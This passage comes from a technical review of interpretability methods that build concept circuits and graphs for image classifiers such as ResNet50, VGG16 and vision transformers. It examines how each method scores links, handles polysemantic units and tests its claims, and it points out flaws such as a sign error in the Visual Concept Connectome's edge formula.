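Kwon and colleagues tested the links separately in the last block of ResNet50. They removed the links in order of sensitivity, starting with the highest, and performance fell steadily. When they inserted the links in the same order, performance rose. Sensitivity therefore indicates which links matter, at least near the output.

Cross-Layer Attribution did slightly better in this test, with steeper curves in both directions. Kwon and colleagues respond that it produces a single circuit, while their method separates the concepts. That is a reasonable defence if the separation works, but the test doesn't check this, because it measures only how well each method ranks links. It also doesn't show how good the ranking is in the lower layers, where most of the graph lies.

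In a user study, 33 people rated the circuits on a scale from 1 to 5. The circuits averaged 3.65 for relevance to the photograph, 4.0 for covering its different concepts and 4.45 for representing what several images had in common. Kwon and colleagues suggest that relevance scored lowest because the circuits also include the background. More than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate, and 70% agreed that the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than Visual Concept Connectome, which builds one graph per class.

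The ratings suggest that people can make sense of the diagrams, but they are weak evidence that the links are correct. The diagrams show each unit as four images chosen from its top ten, and the Semantic Flow Score links units that share top images, so neighbouring nodes will often look alike. People would probably find many of those links sensible even if one unit had no influence on the other.

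Users can also look for circuits that several images share. The method found a circuit for a pattern radiating from a centre in images of a daisy and a peacock, and one for wheels in images of tanks, minibuses and moving vans. Such circuits may help users find features that don't belong to any one class.

### A schipperke labelled as a soccer ball

In the most practical example, ResNet50 mislabelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Kwon and colleagues extracted the circuits from the last block, then zeroed or doubled the activations in each circuit and recorded the change in the schipperke logit.

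Zeroing a circuit whose top images resemble soccer balls raised the schipperke logit most. Doubling the activations in a circuit for black objects also raised it, more than doubling any other circuit did. This suggests that the network detected both something like the texture of a ball, which lowered the logit for the correct label, and black fur, which raised it. The paper's caption swaps the two labels, but the project page links the ball texture to the wrong prediction and the black objects to the correct one.

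The audit is more convincing than the user study because it changes the network and measures the result. Even so, a higher schipperke logit doesn't mean the network would have corrected the label, because the soccer-ball logit may have stayed higher. Kwon and colleagues also picked the circuits with the largest effects in a single photograph. Some circuits will always have the largest effects, so a comparison with random groups of units would show whether these were exceptional.

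The explanation would be much stronger if the same circuits raised the logit on other misclassified schipperkes. Testing this would also show whether the problem lies in how the network recognises the breed or only in something about this photograph.

### What the two scores leave out

The audit depends on the ball circuit's negative effect on the schipperke logit, but the sensitivity score discards negative effects inside the graph. For example, zeroing the fluffy unit raised the smooth-metal unit by 2, a larger change than the drop of 1.5 in the lampshade unit. But the smooth-metal unit gets a score of zero, so the graph doesn't show that fluffy textures inhibit it.

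Dividing by the total also hides how strong the links are. If all the drops in the table were a hundred times smaller, the scores would be the same. A thick edge therefore shows that a target is among those most affected by its source, but the effect may be tiny. Edges from different sources aren't directly comparable.

The method zeroes one source unit at a time because testing every combination would take an impossible number of runs. If two units can each compensate for the loss of the other, both links can therefore score zero, even though the target depends entirely on the pair.

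The Semantic Flow Score has a different weakness. It measures shared images, not influence, and because both lists have the same length, swapping the source and target gives the same score. This would be a serious problem if the method used the score alone, but the method also uses the sensitivity score to check that the target responds when the source changes.

The Semantic Flow Score removes some real links, which is more worrying. A wheel unit may respond most strongly to close-ups of bicycle wheels, while the car unit above it responds most strongly to whole cars. The car unit can depend heavily on the wheel unit without sharing any of its top images. The method therefore favours chains of units with similar meanings, such as one shade of blue leading to another. It may miss links that combine simple features into something new, which are often the links researchers most want to find.

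Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that some strong links remain hard to interpret and that one concept may be spread over several circuits, especially when the cut-offs are strict. Conversely, if a root is polysemantic, its circuit may mix the concepts it responds to. A circuit is therefore better understood as what follows from one active unit than as the network's full representation of a concept.

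### Later work on concept circuits

The closest successors from 2026 study vision transformers and mostly replace single units with learned features. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, trained a second network to imitate part of a transformer's computation using only a few active features at a time. Much like Kwon and colleagues, they measured each link in two parts, a fixed weight between two features and how often both are active on the same input. They multiplied these, so a weight of 2 between features active together 10% of the time becomes 0.2.

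They also tested each part of the score alone. For each of 50 ImageNet classes, they took the ten features with the highest combined scores and replaced them with their average values. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%, compared with 48% when they chose the features by weight alone and 50% by shared activity alone. The combined score also did best in two other transformers. This supports using both kinds of information, although shared activity across many images is a broader measure than overlap between a few top images.

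Chen and colleagues also interpret some links with a high weight and little shared activity as shortcuts, in which the network relies on a feature that is often missing from images of the class. In one transformer, the class "hummingbird" had such a link from a feature for bird feeders, and "freight car" had one from a feature for graffiti. The Semantic Flow Score could well remove these links, which would make the shortcuts harder to notice.

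For individual images, Chen and colleagues build a single graph and keep the features that contribute most to the logits. A graph for a school bus led from colours and textures to wheels and windows, and then to the bus. They tested sufficiency by replacing all the features outside the graph with their averages and computing

(score with the graph − score with nothing kept) / (intact score − score with nothing kept)

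If the intact logit is 17, the graph alone gives 14 and an empty graph gives 2, the result is (14 − 2)/(17 − 2), or 0.8. Kwon and colleagues could apply the same test to their circuits, but a high result would show only that the circuits together preserve the prediction, not that each one carries a separate concept.

Żukowska and colleagues instead keep or remove individual links. They argue that earlier work on vision circuits identifies important components without showing how information passes between them. Their method can remove one of a component's connections and keep the rest, whereas zeroing a unit removes them all. They chose cut-offs so that performance stayed above 80% of the original when only the circuit carried information about the object. However, their nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, which are too coarse to isolate a feature such as a clock.

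A link found in one photograph may also be absent from another. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) raises this problem for methods that measure the strength of links between features on particular inputs. The sensitivity score has the same problem, since a different input may silence the target unit in another photograph.

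## What should a node stand for when one unit responds to several things?

A path through a polysemantic unit can join unrelated concepts. Suppose a unit responds to both cat faces and car fronts, like the one Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1. Units for whiskers and headlights feed it, and it feeds a unit for cats and a unit for cars. One of the four paths through it leads from whiskers to cars.

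The path from whiskers to the car unit reflects a real effect. On a photograph of a cat, the whiskers activate the mixed unit, which slightly increases the car unit's activation, and other units have to counteract the increase. But anyone reading the graph would wrongly conclude that the network uses whiskers to detect cars.

Mixed units seem to be a minority, at least near the output of a ResNet50. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (*PURE*, 2024) took the 100 images that most activate each of the 2,048 units in the second-to-last layer and cropped each image to the part that mattered for the activation. They used CLIP to measure how alike the crops were and divided each unit's crops into two clusters. For a few hundred units the clusters were clearly separate, which suggests that those units respond to more than one thing.

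*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) scored units in two stages of a ResNet50 and found the later stage more polysemantic. One of the score's three parts is uninformative because it compares how well a unit's image patches cluster before and after a random rotation of the data, and rotation doesn't change the distances between patches. The finding therefore depends on the other two parts, which check whether the clusters match different classes and whether each cluster has one clearly best description.

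Things that seem unrelated to a person or to another model may still share a feature that a unit detects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that networks may use concepts for which people have no words. Dreyer and colleagues examined a unit that responds to toy windmills and dogs' ears, apparently because both contain triangles. CLIP puts the windmills and the dogs in different clusters, but splitting the unit that way would hide what it detects.

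Researchers have tried splitting a mixed unit into several nodes, using groups of units as nodes, and giving each unit several labels.

### Splitting a unit into object parts

In *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018) split units into nodes that stand for parts of an object. A unit may respond to both the head and the neck of a horse, so its feature map has a peak at each. The two peaks become separate nodes if each keeps a steady position relative to other parts across photographs. An edge links two nodes in neighbouring layers that are active together and keep roughly the same distance and direction from each other.

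The researchers built one graph per animal category. They fine-tuned a network to tell the animal from background images, and used photographs cropped to the animal. For VGG16, they chose four of the thirteen convolutional layers and split each unit into 40 nodes in the lower two and 20 in the upper two. This turns 2,048 units into 61,440 nodes. The complete graph is too large to read, so their drawing shows 1% of the nodes.

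The procedure starts with the top layer and works down. In each layer, it goes as follows:

1. Give every node a random position.
2. For each activation in the training photographs, estimate how likely each of the unit's nodes is to account for it. A spare node takes the activations that fit no part.
3. Move each node to fit its activations better.
4. For each node, choose the 15 nodes in the layer above that best predict its position.
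5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 20 rounds.

Steps 2 and 3 are a form of expectation-maximisation, a standard way to fit overlapping clusters. The prediction in step 4 uses only relative positions. If a horse's ear is usually 40 pixels above its muzzle, the predicted peak for the ear node is 40 pixels above the muzzle node's position in that photograph. The top layer has no layer above it, so each of its nodes has a fixed expected position in the cropped photograph.

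To place a node in a new photograph, the method multiplies each activation of the unit by a bell curve centered on the node's expected position. Suppose the unit has a peak of 5 at the neck, 100 pixels from where the ear should be, and a peak of 3 that is 5 pixels from where the ear should be. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of 20 pixels, the score is almost zero for the first peak and about 2.9 for the second. The ear node is therefore placed at the weaker peak, and a neck node can be placed at the other.

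### Does a part node stay on its part?

Zhang and colleagues first measured how much the distance from a node to the animal's head, back and tail varied between photographs. The standard deviation, as a share of the image diagonal, was 0.064 for VGG16's nodes and 0.140 for its original units. In three other networks, it was 36% to 45% lower for nodes than for units. Part of this advantage comes from the method itself, which fits its nodes to have steady positions. A baseline that always picked the same spot in the cropped photographs might also have done fairly well, but the comparison didn't include one.

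They then used the nodes to find animals' heads, with only three labelled heads per category. They predicted where the head was in a new photograph by combining votes from nodes that lay near the labelled heads. The table gives the normalised distance between the predicted and true positions, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Explanatory graph | Same team's earlier method | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
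| CUB200-2011 (birds) | 0.086 | 0.092 | 0.233 |
| Pascal VOC Part (6 animals) | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0.244 |
| ILSVRC Animal-Part (30 animals) | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.184 |

The explanatory graph finds patterns in the network without labels, and does as well as the team's earlier method, which used labelled parts to pick them. That is useful, but both methods use the same voting scheme, which may explain much of their lead over the other methods.

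*Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the paper, also counts how often the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least half. This happened for 39.1% of heads in the Animal-Part set, compared with 31.9% for the best competitor, and for 20.3% in Pascal VOC Part, compared with 15.5%. For cows it was 8.2%, compared with 18.7%. The researchers explain that their method finds the centre of a part and doesn't model its size.

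The nodes track object parts quite well, but that is little evidence about the edges. Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) object in *NeurFlow* that the edges have no meaningful weights, so the graph cannot show how much one component contributes to another or to the prediction. The edges also describe the animal's anatomy at least as much as the network's connections. For example, a bird's beak and tail stay a fairly steady distance apart in side views, so two nodes for them could get an edge even if the kernel between their units were close to zero.

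Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation and concede in the longer version that textures remain hard to separate. Stripes or fur can appear anywhere on an animal, so they have no steady position to learn. The method also never has to separate cats from cars within a unit, because each graph covers only one category.

### Splitting a unit by its inputs

A unit can also be split according to its inputs, so that the new nodes are based on the network's own computation. For each of a unit's top 100 images, Dreyer and colleagues calculated activation times gradient for every unit in the layer below. If cat faces activate the unit through whiskers and car fronts activate it through headlights, the two kinds of image produce different lists of scores. The researchers clustered these lists and treated each cluster as a separate "virtual" unit.

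In a ResNet50, clustering images by these scores separated lipstick from boars in one unit and printed letters from orcas in another. Measured with CLIP, the groups were more distinct than those from clustering the activations in the unit's own layer. The activations reflect everything in the photograph, such as a boat in front of the horizon, while the scores include only what affects the chosen unit. But the researcher must choose the number of clusters in advance, and two were too few for a unit with three meanings.

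In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) build the split into the network. They also cluster the contributions behind a unit's strongest activations, but with an algorithm that determines the number of clusters automatically. They then divide the unit's incoming weights among subunits, one for each cluster. A weight that matters clearly more for one cluster goes to that cluster's subunit, and any other weight is shared equally.

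Suppose the mixed unit has weights of 2 from whiskers, 1.5 from headlights and 0.4 from horizontal edges. The cat subunit gets 2, 0 and 0.2, and the car subunit gets 0, 1.5 and 0.2. On a photograph with activations of 1 for whiskers, 0 for headlights and 1 for edges, the subunits output 2.2 and 0.2. These add up to 2.4, the original unit's value before ReLU. The sum is exact for every image, so the network's predictions don't change. Sparse autoencoders, which learn new directions in activation space to use as nodes, only approximate the original activations.

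This split separates the links into the unit but not the links out of it. The next layer receives only the sum of the subunits, so the cat subunit has the same weight to the car unit as the car subunit. The path from whiskers to cars therefore remains, but it now runs through a node labelled "cat face", so a reader can at least see that the connection is odd. Removing the path from the graph would hide a real influence.

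### Groups of units as nodes

Two mixed units together may identify a feature that neither identifies alone. If one unit responds to cat faces and car fronts and another responds to cat faces and tree bark, a cat face is the most likely reason that both are active. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes small networks that represent features this way. One had ten features and five units, and when each feature was rare enough, every feature corresponded to a pair of units. Five units form ten pairs, so each unit took part in four features and none stood for a single feature.

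NeurFlow applies this idea to image classifiers. It builds one graph per class, working down from the class logit. Cao and colleagues take images that the network assigns to the class and cut them into about 2,500 patches at full, half and quarter size. They define a unit's concept as the 50 patches that activate the unit most.

The next step is to find the units in the layer below that define this concept. Researchers can test any set of lower units by removing it, ranking the patches again and counting how many of the original 50 are still in the top 50. If 10 remain, the overlap is 0.2. By default, a set can have at most 16 units. The core units are the set whose removal leaves the smallest overlap.

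There are about 4 × 10³⁹ ways to choose 16 units from a layer of 2,048, so NeurFlow estimates which to choose. It scores each lower unit by integrated gradients with 50 steps, adds up the scores over the 50 patches, and keeps the 16 units with the largest absolute totals. Units that inhibit the target can therefore be core units, unlike in *Granular Concept Circuits*. NeurFlow then repeats the search for each core unit, layer by layer down the network.

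To deal with units that respond to several things, NeurFlow sorts each unit's 50 patches into semantic groups. It describes every patch by the average activation of each unit in the layer below, and clusters patches with similar descriptions. A unit in the graph for "bee" might have one semantic group of petals and another of insects. Each lower unit then gets a separate edge to each semantic group, with the weight

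weightᵢ = scoreᵢ / Σₖ |scoreₖ|

where the sum covers all the core units. If three core units have scores of 6, 3 and −1 for the petal patches, the absolute values add up to 10 and the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.1. For the insect patches, the same three units might have quite different weights. The path from a pink-coloured unit to petals is therefore separate from any path to insects, even though both run through the same upper unit.

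The published algorithm tries only cluster counts of two or more, so it splits even a unit with a single meaning. The last step can repair this by clustering the semantic groups of all the core units in a layer. Units with semantic groups in the same cluster form a node, so one unit can belong to several nodes. The weight between two nodes is the sum of the weights between their members. If the units with weights of 0.6 and 0.3 are in the same node, the weight between that node and the petal patches is 0.9.

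NeurFlow separates fewer meanings than this account suggests, because all its patches come from one class. In a graph for cabs, the mixed unit's top patches show car fronts and no cats, however they are clustered. That suits an explanation of the class "cab", but the graph, like the explanatory graph, doesn't show that the unit responds to both cats and cars.

### How well NeurFlow picks its core units

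Cao and colleagues tested the selection on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). In each layer, they took 50 target units and compared each one's core units with 100 random sets of the same size, for sizes of 10, 30 and 50, which makes 15,000 comparisons per layer. Removing the core units always changed the target's top patches more, on average, than removing a random set. A random set had a larger effect in only a few cases, and then by a negligible margin.

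The NeurFlow paper calls the chosen sets near-optimal, but beating random sets can't establish that, and a comparison with weight size is more demanding. Over 100 target units, removing NeurFlow's 16 choices left a smaller overlap than removing the 16 units with the largest weights. The difference was 0.082 in ResNet50, or about four of the 50 patches, and 0.013 in GoogLeNet, or less than one patch. Weight size may be nearly as good for finding the inputs of a single unit in the next layer, but unlike integrated gradients, it doesn't work across a block of several layers.

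The second test covered predictions for 50 classes. Masking the core units (setting them to zero) reduced accuracy much more than masking the same number of random units. In one of GoogLeNet's last layers, masking the core units reduced accuracy to almost zero, while random masking had little effect. Keeping the core units and masking all others in the same layers preserved accuracy far better than keeping random units. The results were unstable with only 4 or 8 core units per target, but with 20 or 24 the loss of accuracy was negligible.

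Together, the two results are better evidence than most such graphs have, because they cover both necessity and sufficiency. The researchers also added 50% more units to see whether the graph had missed anything important. This made almost no difference in ResNet50, but in GoogLeNet it raised accuracy by 25% in the most severe case. The researchers don't report whether a circuit for one class still rejects images of other classes, a gap also present in the tests by Hu and colleagues.

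In a third experiment, Cao and colleagues tested whether the scores behind the edge weights predict the effect of removing units. For ten target units, they removed 500 random sets of lower units and compared the change in the target's top patches with the sum of each set's absolute scores. For sets of one unit, the correlation was above 0.6 in every layer of both networks and almost perfect in several layers of ResNet50. It declined as the sets grew towards 50 units.

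The decline matters for a method whose nodes are groups. Adding up scores ignores redundancy, which is likely among units that respond to the same patches, so edges between single units are more trustworthy than edges between groups. Cao and colleagues consider the correlations good enough for small sets. That seems fair for ranking links, but less so for treating a link of 0.9 as three times as strong as one of 0.3.

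### Petals and green backgrounds

The most useful example is ResNet50's class "bee". Cao and colleagues report that Kim and five co-authors automatically generated captions for the network's predictions and looked for frequent words. Flower petals came up often for "bee", which suggested that the network relied on them. But bees sit on flowers, so the captions would often mention petals even if the network ignored them.

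In the network's last block, NeurFlow found three groups of units, whose patches showed pink petals, green backgrounds and bees. To measure whether a photograph activates a group, Cao and colleagues divide each unit's activation by its maximum and take the geometric mean. Two units at 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.85, but two units at 0.9 and 0.01 give only 0.09. Because a high score requires all the units to be active, a group can be specific even when each of its units responds to several things.

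Most of the photographs that the network wrongly labelled "bee" scored high for petals and green backgrounds. When the researchers masked the groups of units that respond to these features, the probabilities changed drastically and the label was no longer "bee". Masking random units changed very little. The images whose bee logit fell most when each group was masked also showed petals or greenery.

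This is good evidence that the network uses the two groups of units to recognise bees, which the captions could not show. It also revealed the green background, which the captions had not mentioned. It is less certain that the groups represent petals, because Cao and colleagues chose the names from example patches and the groups may respond to anything pink and soft-edged. Editing the flowers out of the photographs and rerunning the intact network would test directly whether it relies on petals.

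### What splitting and grouping each lose

An experiment on a group affects everything its units do. If the cat-and-car unit belongs to a group for cat faces, masking the group also removes the unit's response to cars. The network may fail on cars, and a researcher who tests only cats won't notice. With the subunits of Bağcı and colleagues, a researcher can remove the cat part and keep the car part.

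Splitting works only if the unit's two responses depend on different paths through the network. The terrier and cylinder responses that Hamblin and colleagues studied had largely different kernels in the later layers, so the assumption holds for some units. If a unit responds to cat faces and car fronts because both contain two round shapes side by side, the contributions look alike and the method finds one cluster. That may be correct, since the unit then detects a single pattern with two common causes.

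Splitting also treats each unit separately. If "cat face" is spread over ten mixed units, splitting produces ten cat-face nodes, which the graph still needs a way to join. NeurFlow splits each unit's patches before it groups the units, which seems the more promising order. Cao and colleagues also suppose that the network itself works with groups of units, but their tests don't settle that. A useful test would mask a whole group, check whether the damage exceeds the sum of its members' separate effects, and compare the result with other sets of equally important units.

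### Several labels for each unit

A third option keeps the unit as the node and attaches a list of concepts to it. *ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of concepts and records how strongly each applies to each unit on each photograph. A link between two units becomes a table with a row for each concept in the lower unit and a column for each concept in the upper one. In the table for a link into the cat-and-car unit, the "whiskers" row could have a high value under "cat face" and a low value under "car front", so the table could distinguish the routes that a single edge merges.

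Mu and colleagues compute the scores indirectly. For each unit, they generate a picture of the pattern the unit has learned and blend it with the photograph. They run the blended image through the network and then through an extra module, trained together with the network, that distributes attention scores across the listed concepts. They assign the resulting scores to the unit whose pattern they blended in.

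They then compare two neighbouring units over many photographs using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of images and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of image i. Suppose "vertical stroke" in the lower unit ranks five images 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and "digit 7" in the upper unit ranks them 2, 1, 3, 4, 5. The squared differences add up to 2, so ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. If the absolute value of ρ exceeds a threshold, the method adds a link from "vertical stroke" to "digit 7". To limit the number of links, it considers only each unit's strongest concepts and leaves out links from a concept to itself.

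Mu and colleagues tried this on two small networks. One, with three layers and 21 listed concepts, sorted handwritten digits into odd and even. The other, with five layers and 49 concepts, sorted ten kinds of animal into carnivores and herbivores. For the digit 7, the links led from a vertical stroke and a curve to a cornered shape and then to the digit. For seals, they led from "black" and "furry" to "tail" and "claw", then to "fast" and then to "seal".

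These sequences are easy to follow, but strokes, corners and sevens appear together in images, as beaks and eyes do, so their scores would correlate even if the units did not depend on each other. The procedure makes this worse because both units' scores come from the same photograph passing through the same network, with only the blended pattern changed.

The absolute value also discards the sign of the link. Attention is divided among the listed concepts, so a unit that responds to something missing from the list still gets labels. For example, "fast" is an odd label for something in a photograph, and may appear only because it is on the list for seals.

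Correlation also has no direction, so the method can link a complex concept in a lower layer to a simpler one above, such as a digit to a stroke. Mu and colleagues call this a backward flow. They found that most connected pairs of digit units had both forward and backward links, and suggest that simple and complex concepts interact in both directions to refine each other. But activations in these networks pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so a digit detected above can't refine a stroke below. The backward links are a sign that the method detects shared variation between images.

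A pruning test provides some causal evidence. Mu and colleagues cut the weights between units that ConceptFlow had linked, starting with the strongest correlations. In the digit network, accuracy fell to chance level, about 50%, after they cut roughly 30% of all connections. When they instead cut connections between units that ConceptFlow had not linked, accuracy was still around 60% with nearly 95% of them gone. The connections between linked units clearly matter more to this network as a whole.

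The result for the animal network was less clear. Cutting the linked connections didn't cause the steepest fall, but accuracy eventually dropped to 40%, while other kinds of pruning ended near 60%. The two answers were split about 60 to 40, which could explain both figures, because a broken network that always gives the same answer scores 60% or 40%, depending on which answer it gives. This explanation is simpler than that of Mu and colleagues, who take a result below chance as a sign that they had destroyed essential semantic structure.

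Neither result tests the concept labels. Cutting a connection removes everything that passes between two units, so accuracy would drop by the same amount if the labels were shuffled. If "cornered shape" leads to "digit 7", cutting the connections with that label should harm the recognition of sevens much more than zeros. Researchers can test this on an odd-or-even network because they know which digit each image contains.

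## What do the graphs show about how layers depend on one another?

With graphs for many images or classes, researchers can count the nodes in each layer and the links per node, or compare the graphs of two images, and track how these measurements change from the first layer to the last. Most of the resulting curves suggest that a network starts with many general features and ends with a few that are specific to one class. Part of this pattern comes from the methods, though, so the curves need some checking.

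### The Visual Concept Connectome

*Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) takes its name from the neuroscience term for a full map of a brain's connections. The method builds one graph per class from 50 images, using the layers the user chooses. Each node is a point in a layer's activation space, so it can involve all the layer's units.

The first step divides the images into regions, from the top layer down. In the highest chosen layer, it groups neighbouring positions where the units have similar activations, which might separate a tow truck from the road. It then divides each region into smaller regions for the next chosen layer down, using that layer's activations, so the truck might split into wheels, cab and crane.

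The second step groups similar regions across the 50 images. The method blanks out everything outside each region, runs the result through the network and averages each unit's activation over all positions, which gives each region one list of numbers per layer. The method then clusters these lists, and the centre of each cluster becomes a node, which Kowal and colleagues call a concept.

The third step computes the edges. To link "wheel" in a lower layer to "wheel on the road" in a higher one, the researchers train a simple classifier to tell wheel regions from random images. The classifier gives them a direction towards "wheel" in the lower layer's activation space. For every region in "wheel on the road", they then use the gradient to estimate the effect of a small step in that direction. The edge weight is the share of regions whose higher-layer activations would move closer to the centre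 of "wheel on the road". If 45 of 50 would, the weight is 0.9. For edges into the class, the weight is the share of images for which the step would raise the logit.

In a graph of VGG16 for the class "tow truck", concepts for wheels and patches of asphalt led to a concept for "wheel on the road" in the ninth convolutional layer. The last convolutional layer had one concept for tow trucks and another for their surroundings, both strongly linked to the class.

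### A missing minus sign

The formula printed for the edges contradicts this description. For each region, it calculates

S = ∇‖f(a) − q‖ · v

Here a is the lower activations, f is the part of the network between the two layers, q is the centre of the upper concept and v is the direction of the lower concept. The double bars denote distance, so S is the rate at which the distance to the upper concept changes during the step. The edge weight is the share of regions where S is positive.

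Suppose each layer has one unit, with f(a) = 2a, a = 3 and the centre q = 10. The upper activation is 6, which is 4 from the centre. Raising a to 3.1 moves the activation closer, to 6.2, and cuts the distance to 3.8, but S is −2 because the distance is shrinking. The formula therefore counts the regions that move away, contrary to the text beside it, where a positive score means moving closer.

The pseudocode in the appendix doesn't resolve this. It has the same gradient without a minus sign, and it counts the regions where S is greater than 1 instead of 0, so the result would also depend on the scale of the activations.

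The most likely explanation is that the printed formula is missing a minus sign and the published weights mean what the text says. If the program followed the printed formula, a weight of 0.9 would really be 0.1. Kowal and colleagues found that concepts with stronger paths to the class also tend to produce higher logits for it, which fits this explanation. But this result doesn't settle the question, because every path ends with a link into the class, and those links use a different formula with the correct sign.

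### From twenty concepts to two

A graph of four layers takes about 15 minutes to compute on one graphics card, and a graph of all layers takes about 36 hours. Kowal and colleagues therefore built four-layer graphs for 50 random ImageNet classes in three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, but all-layer graphs for only ten classes in VGG16, MobileNetV3 and a transformer called MViT. The 30 all-layer graphs would take one card about 45 days.

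In the all-layer graphs, the number of concepts peaked at about 20 per layer, 30–40% of the way through the network, and fell to about two in the final layer, typically the object and its background. Each concept had between 5 and 15 links until near the end of the network, where the number of links per concept also fell to about two.

It is tempting to conclude that the network gradually merges many simple features into two complex ones. But the method starts with 25 clusters in every layer and deletes the small ones, so it can never find more than 25 concepts, and the deletion rule treats layers differently. It keeps a cluster only if its number of regions is at least

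−102 + 217/(1 + e^(−0.0004t))

The paper doesn't define t, but its explanation of the rule suggests that t is the number of regions in the layer. The table applies the formula to ResNet50. Kowal and colleagues report the average region size and the number of concepts. The columns between those two are calculated from the region size, assuming that the regions cover each image without overlapping.

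| Layer group | Region size (share of image) | Regions in 50 images | Average regions per cluster | Regions needed to keep a cluster | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 1,190 | 48 | 32 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 11.9% | 420 | 17 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 23.9% | 209 | 8 | 11 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 47.9% | 104 | 4 | 9 | 3.0 |

An average cluster persists in the first two groups but not in the last two. Each layer's regions are subdivisions of those in the layer above, so the number of regions can't increase towards the top. The method would therefore tend to find fewer concepts in later layers even if the network had just as many there. The score used to choose the number of regions also works only for two or more, so every image has at least two regions in the top layer, which makes a final split into object and background less surprising.

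The number of concepts probably also depends on how many layers the user includes, because each extra layer adds another round of subdivision. This may be why the all-layer graphs peaked at about 20 concepts, while the four-layer graphs of ResNet50 had at most about 10. In the all-layer graphs, the number of concepts rises from the earliest layers to the peak. The rule can't explain this rise, because the earliest layers have the most regions, so the rise may reflect something about the networks.

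The number of links also depends on the number of concepts. In ResNet50's four-layer graphs, the average number of links per concept was 5.5, 4.9, 2.8 and 2.9 from the first layer group to the last. The final figure makes sense only as the number of links coming into the class. If the others also count incoming links, each concept was linked to about 52%, 62% and 55% of the concepts in the group below, and the class to almost all the concepts in the group below it. In that case, the number of links per concept fell because there were fewer concepts to link to, while the share of possible links between concepts stayed much the same.

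### What the edge weights hide

Kowal and colleagues describe the early layers as having more concepts and weaker links than the later ones. In ResNet50, the average link weights were 0.41, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.92.

An unrelated direction should give a weight of 0.5, because a step in that direction would move about as many regions closer to the upper concept as further away. Kowal and colleagues use 0.5 as the baseline in a statistical test with 20 sets of random images, and they delete links that don't differ significantly from it. The test keeps links well below 0.5 as well as those above it, so an average of 0.41 can combine lower concepts that push towards the upper one with others that push away from it.

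The last of ResNet50's four averages, 0.92, is the only one far from 0.5. It is for the links into the class, where the method measures changes in a logit instead of distances, which may partly explain the jump from 0.48. Reversing the sign of the other links would change their averages to 0.59, 0.45 and 0.52, which still wouldn't rise steadily.

In the all-layer graphs, the trend in average weight also differs between models. The average falls in the later layers of VGG16, drops sharply just before the final layer of MobileNetV3 and stays about the same throughout MViT.

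A link's weight is the fraction of regions that a step towards the lower concept would bring closer to the upper concept, regardless of how much closer. Suppose a step towards one lower concept would bring all 100 regions closer by 0.001 each. That concept's link has a weight of 1. If a step towards another lower concept would bring 60 regions closer by 2 each and move 40 away by 0.1 each, its link has a weight of only 0.6, although the step changes the upper layer far more.

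Averaging along a path also hides weak links. To measure how strongly a concept connects to the class, Kowal and colleagues average the weights along each path and then average over all paths. A path with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.5, the same as a path with two weights of 0.5, although the 0.1 means that the second step leads away from the next concept in 90% of the regions. Taking the lowest weight on each path would reveal such a link.

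The score compared with path strength has a similar problem, because it adds up the class logits for all the regions that belong to a concept without dividing by the number of regions. A concept with 200 regions and a logit of 5 for each scores 1,000, while one with 50 regions and a logit of 10 for each scores only 500. The positive correlation between path strength and this total is therefore weak evidence about any individual edge.

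In a separate test of the nodes, Kowal and colleagues weakened one concept in each of four layers by subtracting its direction from the activations. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. But a concept's direction is its centre, an average of real activations, so subtracting it tends to shrink most active units at once, which subtracting a random direction doesn't do. Subtracting the centres of concepts from another class would have been a stricter comparison.

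Even if the nodes matter, the graph doesn't show which units encode them. *Granular Concept Circuits* makes this objection. The limitation comes from using nodes that can involve a whole layer.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

In the four-layer graphs, the number of links per concept fell steadily with depth in convolutional networks but stayed level in transformers until the last layer. The weights of the final links also varied more in transformers. Kowal and colleagues suggest that transformers are better at distinguishing important concepts from unimportant ones, which might explain why they classify images more accurately.

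The difference in variation could have a simpler cause. A share can't exceed 1, so weights that average 0.92 have little room to vary. Two concepts that raise the logit in nearly every image both get weights close to 1, even if one raises it ten times as much as the other. The convolutional networks may distinguish between concepts by the size of their effects, which the weights don't measure.

Training may matter as much as architecture. Kowal and colleagues found that the final links had an average weight of 0.92 in the usual ResNet50 and 0.63 in a version trained by the CLIP method. Convolutional networks also had fewer simple concepts in their early layers if they had learned from images with altered textures, or without labels from images with altered colours, probably because neither kind of training rewards a network for relying on the property that keeps changing.

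For the class "tow truck", more than half of the concepts in the last two chosen layers of ResNet50 showed mainly background, compared with only one in MViT. This comparison covers only one class and one network of each kind.

### Edges that measure size

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, describe a more recent graph whose edges include sizes. Their graph traces single images, whereas they regard the Visual Concept Connectome as a summary of a class. For each layer, they collected the activations of all units at one position in each of 50,000 images, clustered them, and used the cluster centres as concepts. To trace an image, they approximate the activations at each position as a weighted sum of a few concepts.

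Integrated gradients produce the edges by dividing a score among the lower layer's concepts. The score measures how closely the upper layer's activations align with the direction of the chosen upper concept, giving more weight to positions where that concept is strong. Each lower concept's share can be large, small or negative.

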